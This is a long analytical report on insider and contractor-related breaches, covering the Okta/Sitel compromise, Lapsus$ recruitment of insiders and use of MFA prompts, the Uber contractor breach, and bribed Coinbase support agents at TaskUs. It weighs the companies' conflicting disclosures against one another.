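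The case went back to Lasnik, and in late 2025 he again sentenced Thompson to time served. CyberScoop's *Court reimposes original sentence for Capital One hacker*, which reproduces his order, gives the other terms as five years of supervised release, including three of home confinement, and 250 hours of community service. The advisory range was now 135 to 168 months, and prosecutors had again asked for 84 months. Lasnik admitted he had done a "poor job of articulating the reasons" the first time. He now relied partly on her three years under supervision without a new offence. He acknowledged the appeal court's view that probation alone would not deter other hackers, but decided that other considerations outweighed it in her case. He also kept the $40.7 million restitution order, which, according to the court documents, is expected to leave her living paycheck to paycheck until she retires.

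## The 2022 Okta compromise as the companies disclosed it

In January 2022, attackers took control of a computer used by a support engineer at Sitel, an outsourcer working for Okta. Okta is an American company that manages employee logins for other organisations, and it had more than 15,000 customers, including the US Justice Department. It did not start notifying them until March 22, after the extortion group Lapsus$ had posted screenshots online.

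Most of what is known about the 2022 Okta compromise comes from Okta and Sitel, whereas the FBI and a jury examined the account of the Capital One breach. Okta revised its account several times, but outsiders can partly check both companies' statements against a leaked part of a forensic report.

### What Sitel's engineers could see and change

Each Okta customer has a "tenant", its own section of the service, which holds its user accounts and login rules. Okta (2022) said that support engineers did most of their work on tenants through an internal program called SuperUser. According to the company, these engineers could look up a customer's users, read a tenant's event log, switch product features on and off, and reset passwords and MFA. They could not create or delete users, download the customer's database or open Okta's source code.

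The resets were the most dangerous of these powers. After a password reset, the user gets a link or a temporary password by email, and the engineer never sees the new password. Okta argued in *Frequently Asked Questions Regarding the January 2022 Compromise* (2022) that an attacker in the engineer's position could trigger resets repeatedly but could not log in without also controlling the user's mailbox. This argument is less reassuring about MFA, because an attacker who already had a user's password might have needed only the engineer's power to remove the second factor.

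Lapsus$ claimed it could have reset passwords and MFA for about 95 percent of Okta's customers, according to The Record's *Okta ‘identifying and contacting’ customers potentially affected by Lapsus$ breach*. Nobody has confirmed the figure.

Okta told engineers to get an administrator's consent before they reset anything for a customer. This seems to have been a rule that the software did not enforce, so an intruder using an engineer's computer could ignore it. "Impersonation", which lets an engineer view a tenant as the customer's administrator sees it, had a firmer limit. The customer's most senior administrator had to switch it on, and the access expired after eight hours by default.

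### From the alert to the screenshots

At 23:18 UTC on January 20, Okta's security team received an alert that someone in a new location had added a password to a Sitel engineer's Okta account. The engineer did not accept the MFA request that followed, so the login failed. Okta ended the engineer's sessions and suspended the account at 00:28, 70 minutes after the alert.

But the attackers also had a remote desktop connection, which let them operate the mouse and keyboard of a computer that Sitel owned and managed. The engineer had already logged in to Okta on it. MFA checks identity at login, so it didn't stop the attackers from using a session the engineer had already opened.

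Okta later concluded that the attackers had controlled this computer for 25 consecutive minutes on January 21, but it did not publish the time of day. If the date is in UTC, like Okta's timeline, and the suspension cut the attackers off, those 25 minutes fell within the first 28 minutes of the day, when Okta was already investigating the alert. If the attackers were active later, the suspension did not stop them. In both cases, Okta was responding to the failed login and missed the successful intrusion.

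Sitel Group's *Response Regarding the Lapsus$ Breach* (2022) dates the company's hiring of forensic investigators to 12:57 a.m. Eastern time on January 21, about five and a half hours after Okta suspended the account. The companies disagree about who noticed first. Okta wrote that it notified Sitel, which then hired the investigators, while Sitel said it had begun investigating before a client alerted it. In its timeline, Okta lists sending Sitel technical evidence at 18:00 UTC, 12 hours after the hiring, but gives no time for an earlier warning.

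The companies agree that Sitel acted within hours, so the long delay came afterwards. The investigators finished on February 28 and dated their report March 10. Okta received a summary on March 17, 55 days after it suspended the account.

Okta said that in January it knew only of a blocked login and that Sitel had hired investigators. But Sitel says it notified possibly affected clients on January 21. Slashdot's *Lapsus$ Found a Spreadsheet of Passwords as They Breached Okta, Documents Show* quotes a TechCrunch article about another notice to customers, dated January 25. The documents TechCrunch saw traced the incident to the remote-access gateways to the old network of Sykes, an outsourcer Sitel had bought in 2021. If Okta received these notices, it had reason within days to suspect a wider intrusion.

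On March 7, Okta filed an annual report that warned investors in general terms that a security incident could expose customers' data, but did not mention the January compromise. Shareholders sued, and the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California dismissed their claim about this warning because they had not shown what Okta's executives knew when the company filed the report (*In re Okta, Inc. Securities Litigation*, 2023).

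The summary Okta received on March 17 did not include the screenshots, though Okta has conceded that it should have acted on the summary faster. Lapsus$ posted the screenshots at 03:30 UTC on March 22, and Okta connected them to the January incident within 90 minutes. Okta received Sitel's complete report, by then 12 days old, about nine hours after the post.

Okta's customers had even less information. Cloudflare (2022), an internet infrastructure company that used Okta for its employees' logins, learned of the compromise from a tweet. One screenshot showed a Cloudflare employee's email address and a window from which the attacker could have started a password reset. Cloudflare suspended that employee's account and searched its own copies of Okta's logs. It also compared them with its email records because it was not sure it could trust logs from a compromised company. As a precaution, it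 required new passwords for all 144 employees who had changed their password or MFA since December 1. After Cloudflare asked, Okta took almost four hours to confirm that it had found nothing suspicious in Cloudflare's tenants.

The delay could have led to a loss of evidence, because Okta kept tenant logs for only three months. Customers without their own copies would have started losing records of the attack in mid-April.

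### From an "unsuccessful attempt" to 366 customers and then two

Okta gave three different accounts of the incident on March 22 alone.

| Statement (Pacific time) | What Okta said had happened | Customers affected |
|---|---|---|
| March 22, 2:15 a.m. | An attempt to compromise an engineer's account, which the vendor contained | None mentioned |
| March 22, 10:45 a.m. | An "unsuccessful attempt", but also five days of access to an engineer's laptop | No number |
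| March 22, 6:31 p.m. | Attackers may have viewed or acted on customers' data | About 2.5 percent |
| Fuller account soon afterwards | Attackers controlled an engineer's computer remotely | At most 366 |
| April | Attackers controlled one workstation for 25 minutes | Two |

The first two descriptions come from *Official Okta Statement on LAPSUS$ Claims*, published under the name of Okta's chief security officer, Bradbury (2022). "Unsuccessful attempt" was accurate for the login that triggered the alert, but misleading for the incident as a whole. The same statement said that an attacker had access to an engineer's laptop from January 16 to 21. Okta also said that its service "has not been breached", and kept this wording after acknowledging that customers might be affected. The attackers opened customers' tenants through the support tools, so the claim depends on treating those tools as separate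 from the service.

To reach the figure of 366, Okta analysed more than 125,000 log entries and counted every customer whose tenant any Sitel engineer had opened in SuperUser during those five days. Most of this access was presumably ordinary support work, and Okta called the number "overinclusive". It was an upper bound on the customers that the attackers could have reached through SuperUser in that period.

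The figure of two came from a forensic firm that Okta hired. Okta reported the firm's conclusion that the attackers had opened two customers' tenants during the 25 minutes and had seen some information in the messaging program Slack and the task tracker Jira. This did not contradict Okta's earlier figure of 366 customers, which Okta had called the maximum. Some of the coverage missed this distinction. In *Okta says two customers breached during January security incident*, The Record wrote that Okta had initially said 366 customers "were affected".

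Okta gave the forensic report to the customers on its original list but did not name the forensic firm in its announcement. Those customers also received logs of what Sitel's engineers had done in their tenants. They had good reason to look for mistakes, so the figure is more credible than a company's unsupported claim, but the public still has to rely on Okta's summary.

The two numbers also show why Okta needed its vendor's help. Okta's logs recorded what each engineer's account did, but the attackers had used an engineer's open session, so their actions would have looked like the engineer's. To tell the two apart, investigators would probably have needed evidence from the engineer's computer, which Sitel owned.

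Okta should still have warned the 366 customers in January that the attackers might have reached some of them, even though it did not yet know which. In March it took about a day to work through the logs that produced that figure, and it could have done the same in January. Okta admitted in its FAQ that it had made an error and should have "more actively and forcefully compelled information from Sitel". Bill Demirkapi, an independent security researcher, accused it of ignoring obvious signs after the report arrived in March, according to The Hacker News (2022). His criticism covers the five days after the report arrived, but the eight weeks before that seem the more serious failure, because Okta could have checked the logs it had without waiting for Sitel.

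### The leaked timeline and Sitel's reply

On March 28, Demirkapi published a two-page timeline of the attack on Sitel and attributed the document to the security firm Mandiant. According to VentureBeat's *Okta says document appears to be part of report on Lapsus$ breach*, Mandiant declined to comment, but Okta said the document appeared to be part of Sitel's report and was "consistent" with the dates Okta had given.

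The timeline begins with the first compromise of Sitel on January 16. The attackers exploited a known software flaw, disabled a security program with tools from GitHub, and downloaded Mimikatz, a common program for extracting passwords from Windows computers. They moved through the network and created accounts so they could return. IT Pro's *Leaked report on Okta breach reveals finer details of LAPSUS$ operation* adds that the first remote desktop session under the support engineer's account took place on January 19, and that the attackers finally set up rules to forward all of Sitel's incoming and outgoing email. Demirkapi lost his job at the video-call company Zoom after publishing the document.

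This intrusion was much larger than the one Okta described, but the accounts are compatible because attackers could have spent five days inside Sitel and only 25 minutes in Okta's tools. Okta's figure of two covers its own customers and excludes anything the attackers took from Sitel or Sitel's other clients. Sitel's statements do not give a number for those clients.

Sitel said the incident had affected only "a portion of the legacy Sykes network". The documents seen by TechCrunch suggest that the breach went further, since Sitel had apparently told customers that its systems on Microsoft's Azure cloud were also compromised.

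The sharpest dispute was over a spreadsheet called "DomAdmins-LastPass.xlsx", which the attackers opened early on January 21. The name suggests that it held domain administrators' passwords exported from the password manager LastPass. Demirkapi thought the file might have helped the attackers create their accounts. Sitel replied that the file listed account names and the dates of password changes, but no passwords, and had not contributed to the incident. The published descriptions of the timeline show that the attackers opened the file, but not what it contained.

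### Which limits held and what Okta changed

MFA blocked the attackers' attempts to log in to Okta directly. The forensic firm also found that they had not managed to impersonate a customer's administrator or change a tenant's configuration. Requiring the customer's permission probably helped prevent impersonation, and the bans on creating users and downloading databases kept the attackers from doing more with the engineer's account.

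The engineer's role allowed resets of customers' passwords and MFA, but Okta wrote that the attackers were "unable to successfully perform" any. It did not explain whether they had tried or what stopped them. They may have run out of time. Cloudflare had a further safeguard because its employees logged in with hardware keys. An attacker would have had to replace an employee's key as well as the password, which Cloudflare expected to notice easily.

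Okta said it had designed SuperUser to give each engineer only the access the job required. In the shareholders' lawsuit, an unnamed former employee alleged that newer managers had handed out access to the tool "like candy". Her account is weak evidence about what Sitel's engineers could do in January 2022, because it concerned Okta's own staff and she also said that Okta had restricted its sales engineers to read-only access after June 2021.

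Okta cut off Sitel's access on March 26 and ended the relationship. In October, Okta (2022) announced that all its outside support providers now had to work on computers that Okta owned. This change was more useful than dropping Sitel, because Okta would have had the same limited view of any other vendor's computers. Okta expected that managing the machines directly would let it investigate without waiting for a vendor and tell customers the actual damage instead of the potential damage.

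Okta also reduced what engineers could see in the support tool, made the tool's use more visible in customers' logs, and prepared to send urgent warnings by email, text message and phone. Okta's *Approving a Read-Only Impersonation Access Request for a Support Case* describes a process in which a customer's administrator must approve an engineer's request to view the customer's tenant.

Despite these changes, attackers broke into Okta's customer support system in 2023 and eventually exposed data on every client that used it, Cybersecurity Dive reported. Cloudflare was again a target, but this time it detected the attack itself. *How Cloudflare mitigated yet another Okta compromise* (Zaman, Ferreira and colleagues, 2023) traced that October attack to an authentication token that intruders had compromised at Okta and used to enter Cloudflare's tenant.

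## How Lapsus$ recruited insiders and used contractor accounts

Lapsus$, the group that posted the Okta screenshots, attacked dozens of companies and government agencies between late 2021 and September 2022. Investigators knew of eight to ten members in April 2022, mainly in Britain and Brazil, and some were teenagers. The group stole data and threatened to publish it but, unlike ransomware gangs, did not encrypt victims' files. It advertised openly for employees who would give it access to their employers' systems.

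Okta's disclosures describe one attack in detail. The best sources on how Lapsus$ usually operated are two reviews covering many victims, one by Microsoft and one by a US government panel.

### What the two reviews could see

Microsoft (2022) published its account in March, while the attacks were still going on, and called the group DEV-0537. Its security teams had tracked intrusions at many organisations and helped some of them stop an attack before the attackers took any data, so they could describe in detail what the attackers did once inside. But the investigation was unfinished. The post names no victim except Microsoft and does not report how often each method succeeded. Microsoft also sells several of the products it recommends as defences.

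The Cyber Safety Review Board published its *Review of the Attacks Associated with Lapsus$ and Related Threat Groups* in August 2023. The Board, whose members came from government and industry, studied major incidents without assigning blame. For this review it consulted nearly 40 organisations and individuals and about 130 public sources. It could not compel anyone to give evidence, and some known victims declined to take part. It kept many of the other victims anonymous, though they can often be identified from its footnotes.

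The Board studied Lapsus$ together with other groups because they used similar techniques and included some of the same people. It usually wrote of "threat actors" and did not try to settle which attacks Lapsus$ carried out. Most of its findings therefore describe a type of crime, and only those that name Lapsus$ are evidence about the group itself.

The two reviews are not fully independent either. The Board often cites Microsoft's post, including for its account of calls to help desks, so their agreement about those calls adds little evidence. The Board also took some examples from the press, including the disputed spreadsheet from the Okta case, which it described as holding administrators' passwords.

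### Offers of up to $20,000 a week

Sources told Krebs on Security (2022) that Lapsus$ had been recruiting insiders since at least November 2021. That year a core member known as Oklaqq or WhiteDoxbin used Reddit to offer staff at the American mobile carriers AT&T, T-Mobile and Verizon up to $20,000 a week for "inside jobs". According to the Cyber Safety Review Board, the jobs were SIM swaps. In a SIM swap, someone with access to a carrier's systems moves a customer's phone number to the attacker's phone, which then receives the customer's login codes.

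On March 10, 2022, the group posted a broader advertisement on the messaging app Telegram, where its channel had more than 45,000 subscribers later that month. The security company Rapid7 (2022) reported that the group sought employees in telecoms, software and gaming, call centres, and server hosting. They were to provide access through a virtual private network (VPN) or Citrix, software that lets staff use company systems remotely. Call centres and hosting firms probably attracted the group more for their clients' data than for their own. Rapid7 saw the advertisement as a departure from the group's earlier reliance on phishing, but the Reddit posts had appeared months earlier.

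An accomplice needed little technical skill. Microsoft said the employee or contractor had to either hand over credentials and approve the MFA prompt, or install a remote-control program on a work computer. Either way, the company's logs would show a genuine user with a valid login.

The $20,000 Reddit offer was for work at phone companies, but in April, Krebs on Security (2022) listed the figure among Microsoft's findings, as a weekly payment for remote-access credentials. Microsoft's post does not give a sum, and the published accounts of the Telegram advertisement do not include a price for VPN or Citrix access.

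There is much less evidence of actual payments. Microsoft found cases in which the group got in through recruited employees or the employees of suppliers and business partners. These cases are the best evidence that the advertisements worked, but Microsoft does not say how many there were or what anyone earned. The Board also wrote that some attackers paid employees and contractors, who gave up credentials, approved prompts or did the work themselves.

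The Board gives only one figure for what insiders were actually paid, and it is far below the advertised amount. A security researcher told the Board that some phone-shop employees received as little as $500 to $1,000 to carry out SIM swaps, though not necessarily for Lapsus$. At that rate, the $20,000 offered on Reddit would buy 20 to 40 swaps, so it may have been a realistic price for a week of steady fraud. Neither review documents anyone who earned that much.

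It is also unclear how much money the group had. The FBI told the Board that it had found no evidence of anyone paying Lapsus$ a ransom, while other experts said that some victims had paid. The group also stole cryptocurrency. An online profile written by people who were harassing WhiteDoxbin put his fortune at close to $14 million.

### Bought passwords and repeated prompts

Lapsus$ could often buy a login without knowing anyone at the company. Criminal markets sell passwords and session tokens, which keep a user logged in. Many of these come from malware that copies the credentials saved on an infected computer. A stolen session token can let a thief skip MFA, as the engineer's open session did at Sitel. The Board found that an unskilled attacker could start this way for a few thousand dollars, less than the group was offering one phone-company employee for a week.

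Lapsus$ members bought T-Mobile employees' VPN logins and got into the company's internal tools several times in March 2022, according to chats obtained by Brian Krebs and summarised in ITPro's *LAPSUS$ breached T-Mobile systems, stole source code*. They downloaded more than 30,000 source code repositories. T-Mobile denied that they had obtained customer or government information. Citing the same chats, the Board reports that members also tried to take over phone accounts linked to the FBI and the Defense Department, but failed because those accounts had extra protection.

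If a password was not enough, the attackers kept logging in with it to send its owner one MFA prompt after another, hoping the owner would approve one. This tactic is known as MFA fatigue. According to the Board, the prompts sometimes came late at night, and in a few cases an attacker posed as the help desk in a chat and encouraged the employee to approve a prompt.

The Board concluded that common forms of MFA were not good enough against these attackers. SIM swaps defeat codes sent by text message or phone call. Number matching, in which the user types a number shown on the login screen into an app, was an improvement, and hardware keys were the most resilient. But even a hardware key cannot stop an accomplice who logs in properly and then gives a stranger control of the computer. Microsoft therefore advised companies to watch for these attacks much as they do for malicious insiders, but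 to respond faster.

### Outsourcers and the Uber contractor

The Board found that the attackers targeted several outsourcers to reach their clients. Some of the clients it interviewed had never included their outsourcers in their security planning, even though the outsourcers' staff could access sensitive systems. Most contracts did not clearly state who was responsible for preventing or responding to an attack. After the attacks, some clients took the work back in-house, while those that kept their outsourcers struggled to check whether security had improved.

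These findings are based on interviews with organisations that chose to talk, and the Board does not say how many outsourcers were involved. But the findings fit the Okta case well, where the client had to wait weeks for its vendor's report. The Board recommended that client companies write security requirements into their contracts and hold outsourcers to standards similar to their own.

The ride-hailing company Uber suffered the best-known attack through an individual contractor, in September 2022. In a public update on September 19, Uber said that malware had infected the contractor's personal device and that the attacker had probably bought the contractor's Uber password on a criminal market. The attacker repeatedly tried to log in, and the contractor ignored or refused the MFA prompts but eventually accepted one.

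The attacker then got into several employees' accounts and internal tools, including Slack. The Board lists an administrator's password in a script on a shared network drive among its examples of badly stored credentials, citing the security firm CyberArk's analysis of the Uber breach. If that is right, the contractor's own permissions mattered less than what other people had left accessible, as at Target.

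Uber said the attacker downloaded internal Slack messages and viewed or downloaded information from a tool for managing invoices. It found no sign that the attacker had reached customers' accounts or the databases that held their sensitive information. It shut down affected tools, locked its source code against changes and made employees log in again.

An employee could have made the same mistake with the MFA prompt, so the use of outside staff only partly explains the breach. As at Sitel, the weakness most closely connected with outside work was a device the client company did not own. The Board noted that employees' personal devices had caused the same problem elsewhere. A company-owned computer might have prevented the password from being stolen and sold, and a hardware key would probably have stopped the attacker from logging in with it.

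### Source code from Nvidia, Samsung and Microsoft

The group's most famous thefts were of source code and product designs. The amounts in the table come from the Board, which took them from news reports that sometimes repeated the group's own claims.

| Victim | Reported theft | What is known of the way in |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia, chipmaker | 1 terabyte claimed, about 150 gigabytes published | Phishing, according to Rapid7 |
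| Samsung, electronics maker | 190 gigabytes published | Phishing, according to Rapid7 |
| Microsoft | About 37 gigabytes published, from more than 250 projects | One compromised account |

Rapid7 did not describe either intrusion and mentioned phishing only as the usual method in the group's earlier attacks. Microsoft wrote that the tactics used against it matched those in its post, so the attackers could have paid a bribe, bought a password or used one of several other methods. None of the three thefts can therefore be counted as a breach through an insider or a vendor.

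The Nvidia files included two code-signing certificates, which a software maker uses to prove that a program is its own. Criminals later used them to make malware look legitimate. Lapsus$ also demanded that Nvidia remove a feature that limited cryptocurrency mining on its graphics cards. When that failed, it offered to sell a way around the limit for $1 million and a share of the proceeds.

Microsoft played down the theft, saying that the compromised account had limited access, that no customer data was involved, and that the company's security did not depend on keeping source code secret. Gizmodo reported that the theft was believed to include 90 percent of the code for the search engine Bing and nearly half of the code for Bing Maps and the virtual assistant Cortana. If the published files were genuine, the account had access to a large amount of source code despite its limits.

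Lapsus$ might have taken more if it had kept quiet. Microsoft was already investigating the account when the group boasted of its access on Telegram, and the boast led the company to step in before the download finished. The Board thought that some attackers missed more valuable data because they put speed ahead of strategy.

### Arrests and the British trial

City of London Police arrested seven people aged 16 to 21 in March 2022 and charged two teenagers on April 1. A few days after the arrests, Lapsus$ announced on Telegram that it was "back from vacation" and posted more stolen data. Police arrested a 17-year-old in Oxfordshire on September 22, soon after the attacks on Uber and Rockstar Games, the maker of Grand Theft Auto. Brazilian police arrested another suspect in October. The FBI last saw the group active in September 2022 and thought the arrests probably explained its decline.

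In August 2023, a London jury found that Arion Kurtaj, then 18, had carried out attacks on companies including Uber, Nvidia and Rockstar, the BBC reported. Doctors had judged him unfit to stand trial because of his severe autism, so the jury decided only whether he had committed the acts, not whether he had criminal intent. It convicted a second defendant, a 17-year-old whom the press could not name. That December, a judge sent Kurtaj to a secure hospital indefinitely and gave the younger defendant a youth rehabilitation order.

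The finding links Uber to Lapsus$ more firmly than either review could, because both were written before it. *The CSRB Lapsus$ Report and Arion Kurtaj's Methods Against Rockstar*, an anonymous web page that cites the BBC, adds that Kurtaj was on bail over Nvidia and the British phone company BT/EE when he attacked Rockstar. Police had taken his main laptop, so he used a hotel television, an Amazon Fire TV Stick and a smartphone. This account is plausible, though the page is a poor source.

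### Who used the name after 2022

The Board suspected that remaining members might join other gangs or return under a new name. In 2025 a group called Scattered Lapsus$ Hunters stole data from dozens of large companies. Krebs on Security's *Meet Rey, the Admin of ‘Scattered Lapsus$ Hunters’* (2025) describes it as a probable merger of Lapsus$, Scattered Spider and ShinyHunters. Members of all three came from many of the same chat channels in the Com, a mostly English-speaking criminal community on Telegram and Discord.

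In November 2025 the new group advertised on Telegram for employees of large companies who would give it access to their employers' networks in return for a share of any ransom. The advertisement on Reddit in 2021 had offered a weekly sum instead. Under the new terms, the group needed no money in advance, and an insider would earn nothing if the victim refused to pay but might earn a lot from a large ransom.

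At about the same time, news broke that the security company CrowdStrike had fired an employee for allegedly sharing screenshots of internal systems with the group. CrowdStrike said its systems were never compromised and that it had passed the matter to the police. The case suggests that the group could find insiders even at a security company, but Krebs does not report that the employee answered the advertisement or received any money.

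The evidence that the same people were involved is weak. Krebs traced the group's public face, Rey, to a ransomware gang called Hellcat and to the criminal forum BreachForums, where he had been active since February 2024. Neither links him to the Lapsus$ of 2022. Scattered Spider was not simply a successor to Lapsus$ either. Krebs on Security's *Scattered Spider* reports that a senior member, Tyler Buchanan, admitted to phishing attacks in the summer of 2022, while Lapsus$ was still active.

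In July 2026 a group calling itself Lapsus$ announced its retirement. Lenta.ru's *Группировка Lapsus$* (2026), a Russian news article, quotes its boasts of many seven-figure ransoms and of selling data from the AI company Mercor. The article treats this group as the one that attacked Brazil's health ministry in 2021 and says a core of members survived the arrests. It does not identify anyone who belonged to both groups, and the FBI had seen no activity by the original group after September 2022. A famous name is also useful to any extortionist because it makes threats more frightening.

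The methods and social circle of Lapsus$ have clearly survived, but it is unproven that the organisation itself has continued without a break. The groups around Lapsus$ have also continued to attack. The FBI blamed a contractor's failure to install a security patch for a ShinyHunters breach that exposed personal details of thousands of its employees, according to The Hacker News' *FBI Removes Accenture Contractor After Patch Failure Led to ShinyHunters Breach* (2026). In November 2026 Okta linked callers previously associated with ShinyHunters to a new site for stolen data called INCEPTION. Nobody has confirmed who runs the site, according to The Hacker News' *Okta Links ShinyHunters-Associated Vishing Group to New INCEPTION Data Leak Site* (2026).

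## What lawsuits and company filings show about bribed support agents

Lapsus$ offered insiders large sums, but there is little evidence of what its accomplices earned. In a breach at Coinbase, the largest American cryptocurrency exchange, the alleged bribe was $200 for each photograph of a customer's account. In 2024 and early 2025, criminals bribed support agents outside the United States to copy customers' records. Coinbase later counted more than 69,000 affected customers. Other criminals posed as Coinbase staff and used the records to persuade customers to hand over their cryptocurrency.

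Coinbase confirmed the bribery in an investor filing and a public statement. Most of the detail comes from a weaker source, a lawsuit that customers brought against TaskUs, the Texas outsourcer that employed some of the agents. TaskUs had supplied Coinbase with support staff since 2017. The plaintiffs rely partly on a former TaskUs employee, and TaskUs denies their claims.

### What the two companies acknowledge

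On May 11, 2025, someone emailed Coinbase, claiming to have customer records and internal documents and demanding money to keep them private. Four days later, Coinbase (2025) told investors that the sender appeared to have paid several contractors or employees in support roles abroad. These workers had collected the data from systems they needed for their jobs, so the sender did not have to steal a password or break in.

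The records included names, addresses, phone numbers, account balances, transaction histories and images of passports and driving licences. According to Coinbase, they showed only the last four digits of Social Security numbers. The agents could not reach customers' funds, and the theft did not expose passwords or private keys, the secret codes that control cryptocurrency. The first complaint against TaskUs, as summarised in Bloomberg Tax's *Coinbase’s Customer Service Provider Sued Over Data Breach*, listed Social Security numbers without limiting them to the last four digits. Coinbase's version is probably more accurate, because the company knows what its support screens display and can face penalties for misleading investors.

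The sender demanded $20 million. Coinbase refused and, in *Protecting Our Customers* (2025), offered the same amount as a reward for information leading to the attackers' arrest and conviction. It estimated that the incident would cost $180 million to $400 million, or roughly $2,600 to $5,800 per affected customer. The estimate covered remediation and voluntary refunds to customers who had been tricked, and did not subtract any money Coinbase might recover. Ayan later put the costs at $307 million in *India Arrests Former Coinbase Support Agent Over Data Breach*. Paying the ransom would probably have saved little of this, because some customers had already lost their money.

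TaskUs acknowledges a much smaller part in the theft. It told Fortune that it had identified two people who illegally accessed a client's information (Weiss and Roberts, 2025, *Inside the $400 million Coinbase breach*). It believed that a broader criminal campaign had recruited them and also affected the client's other providers. A person familiar with the incident similarly told Fortune that the hackers approached several outsourcers, succeeded at some of them and got different data from each.

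TaskUs later alleged that Coinbase employees were also involved, but gave no details. TaskUs was facing a lawsuit, so it had an obvious reason to make that claim. Coinbase's own filing does not rule this out, because the phrase "contractors or employees" does not specify whose employees.

### The photographs in Indore

The plaintiffs filed a longer complaint in September 2025. *Suspect in Coinbase hack kept data for more than 10,000 customers* (Weiss, 2025) summarises it in detail. The plaintiffs allege that an employee at TaskUs's service centre in Indore, India, began stealing customer data in September 2024 and agreed to sell it to the hackers, and that she and an accomplice then recruited colleagues. They say the hackers paid $200 for each picture of a customer account, and that she took as many as 200 pictures on some days. According to the complaint, her phone held data on more than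 10,000 customers when TaskUs discovered the theft.

Agents can easily get around software that blocks downloads by photographing the screen. The work computer doesn't record the photos, but it does log each account the agent opens. Someone who photographs 200 accounts in an eight-hour shift has to open one about every two and a half minutes, which should look odd if few of those customers have asked for help.

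The plaintiffs cite the former employee to support their most serious claim, that team leaders and operations managers took part. They also point out that TaskUs dismissed 226 people in Indore in January 2025. They allege that the conspiracy had spread so far that the company could not tell who belonged to it. TaskUs says it found only two employees who stole data.

The dismissals do not settle the dispute. All 226 people worked on the Coinbase account, and an outsourcer might also dismiss a whole team because a client was withdrawing its work. Coinbase has said that it cut ties with the TaskUs staff involved, and later said that it ended the relationship altogether. The plaintiffs also allege that on February 10 TaskUs fired the human resources team investigating the breach, which they call part of "a pattern of concealment". If this happened as they describe, it would be harder to explain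 as a response to lost business.

The plaintiffs' figures allow a rough check of TaskUs's count of two people. At 200 customers a day, one person could have collected 10,000 records in 50 working days, well within the period from September to January. Collecting all 69,000 would have taken one person 345 working days, so two people could not have done it in five months if each picture showed one customer. TaskUs's count can be right only if much of the data came from other outsourcers or if the thieves had a faster method than the one in the complaint.

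### When each company knew

Coinbase dates the theft to December 2024, about three months later than the plaintiffs do. Press accounts differ even more on when Coinbase discovered it. DL News cited a legal filing that put the discovery on May 11, 2025, the day of the extortion email. According to Blockworks' *Coinbase data breach victims mull legal strategy*, the customers' lawyers allege that Coinbase and a third party knew in January and waited until May to alert customers and regulators.

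Coinbase's filing for investors largely explains the difference. The company's security monitoring had detected support staff opening records without a business reason "in the previous months". Coinbase fired those people, increased its fraud checks and warned customers whose data they might have seen. After the email arrived, it concluded that the incidents were part of one campaign. TaskUs says it reported the activity to Coinbase immediately. Coinbase therefore knew early in 2025 that agents had been misusing its data, and it understood the scale on May 11.

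Coinbase did not say in the filing how many customers received the earlier warning, so it is unclear whether customers learned too late. If that warning reached only a few hundred, most of the 69,000 had no reason before May to distrust a caller who knew their balance.

Molly White, who writes a newsletter on the cryptocurrency industry, noted that outside researchers had also warned for months about scammers who seemed to have private Coinbase data. In February 2025 the pseudonymous investigator ZachXBT wrote that users were losing "tens of millions every month". Some of those losses may have had other causes, but the reports gave Coinbase a reason to ask whether the bribed agents it had caught were working for the same buyer. Okta had made a similar mistake in 2022, when it dealt with one blocked login and overlooked the wider intrusion.

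Through its monitoring, Coinbase found some of the thieves before anyone tried to extort it, but if the plaintiffs' starting date is correct, agents had been selling records for around four months by the time it found them.

### From a customer record to a stolen wallet

The stolen records could not be used to log in to customers' Coinbase accounts. Coinbase's *Notice of Data Breach* told customers that attackers want such information to sound credible when they ask a victim to move money. A caller who knows a customer's address and recent transactions seems to be calling from Coinbase. The account balances presumably also helped criminals choose whom to call.

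Weiss and Roberts exchanged messages with a person who claimed to be one of the hackers and a member of the Com, the loose criminal community linked to Lapsus$. He said that his team bribed the agents and passed the data to other groups that specialised in impersonation, under an agreement to split the proceeds. His claims are hard to check, but two security researchers found him credible, and Coinbase did not dispute the authenticity of the emails and account screenshots he shared.

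A separate prosecution shows how the calls work. In December 2025 the Brooklyn District Attorney's Office, in *Brooklyn Man Charged with Stealing nearly $16 Million* (2025), accused Ronald Spektor, 23, of stealing from about 100 Coinbase users. One victim, a Pennsylvania man, received several fake security codes in texts that appeared to come from Coinbase and Google. A caller posing as "Fred Wilson" from Coinbase security then warned him about a suspicious transfer. Callers like this told victims to move their cryptocurrency to a new wallet for safety, but Spektor had access to the wallet and emptied it. The Pennsylvania man lost about $53,150. A court sentenced Spektor to 12 years in 2026, according to Law360's *$16M Coinbase Crypto Thief 'Lolimfeelingevil' Gets 12 Yrs*.

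That call took place in September 2024, the month the plaintiffs say the thefts in Indore began. But prosecutors did not connect Spektor to the bribed agents when they announced the charges, and a scammer needs only a phone number to send someone fake codes. In December 2026, federal prosecutors charged a 21-year-old from the Bronx, alleging that he took more than $6 million from over 50 Coinbase customers with fake security alerts (Stone, 2026, *Fake Coinbase Security Alerts*). He is presumed innocent, and the reported charges do not link him to the agents either.

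One former agent has been arrested over the bribery itself. On December 26, 2025, Coinbase's chief executive, Brian Armstrong, thanked the Hyderabad police for the arrest and wrote "Another one down and more still to come", in a post that The Week (2025) reproduced. He did not name the agent or the agent's employer. Hyderabad is far from Indore, so the agent may have worked for another outsourcer or at another TaskUs site.

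Infosecurity Magazine's *TaskUs Employees Behind Coinbase Breach, US Court Filing Alleges* mentions an earlier arrest, of the main suspect in Indore in January 2025. But the article misattributes the civil plaintiffs' allegations to "prosecutors", and Weiss's fuller account of the same complaint does not mention an arrest, so the January arrest is safer to treat as unconfirmed.

### The earlier theft from Ledger's customers

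TaskUs had already faced a lawsuit over support staff and cryptocurrency owners. Ledger, a French company, makes small devices that store private keys and sold them through an online shop on the Canadian platform Shopify. In September 2020, Shopify announced that two members of its support team had taken customer records from fewer than 200 merchants. Ledger later learned that it was one of those merchants.

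Ledger's customers sued Ledger, Shopify and TaskUs, which provided support services to Shopify. In *Baton v. Ledger SAS* (2024), the US District Court for the Northern District of California was still deciding in July 2024 which claims could go ahead, so its ruling is poor evidence of who did what.

This case involved a longer chain of companies. Customers who bought a Ledger device gave their addresses to Ledger, which ran its shop on Shopify, which outsourced some of its support work. Few buyers could have known that support workers two companies away from Ledger might be able to see their orders. Shop records don't include cryptocurrency balances, but a list of people who bought a device for storing cryptocurrency is useful to the same kind of scammer.

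### What a $200 bribe was worth

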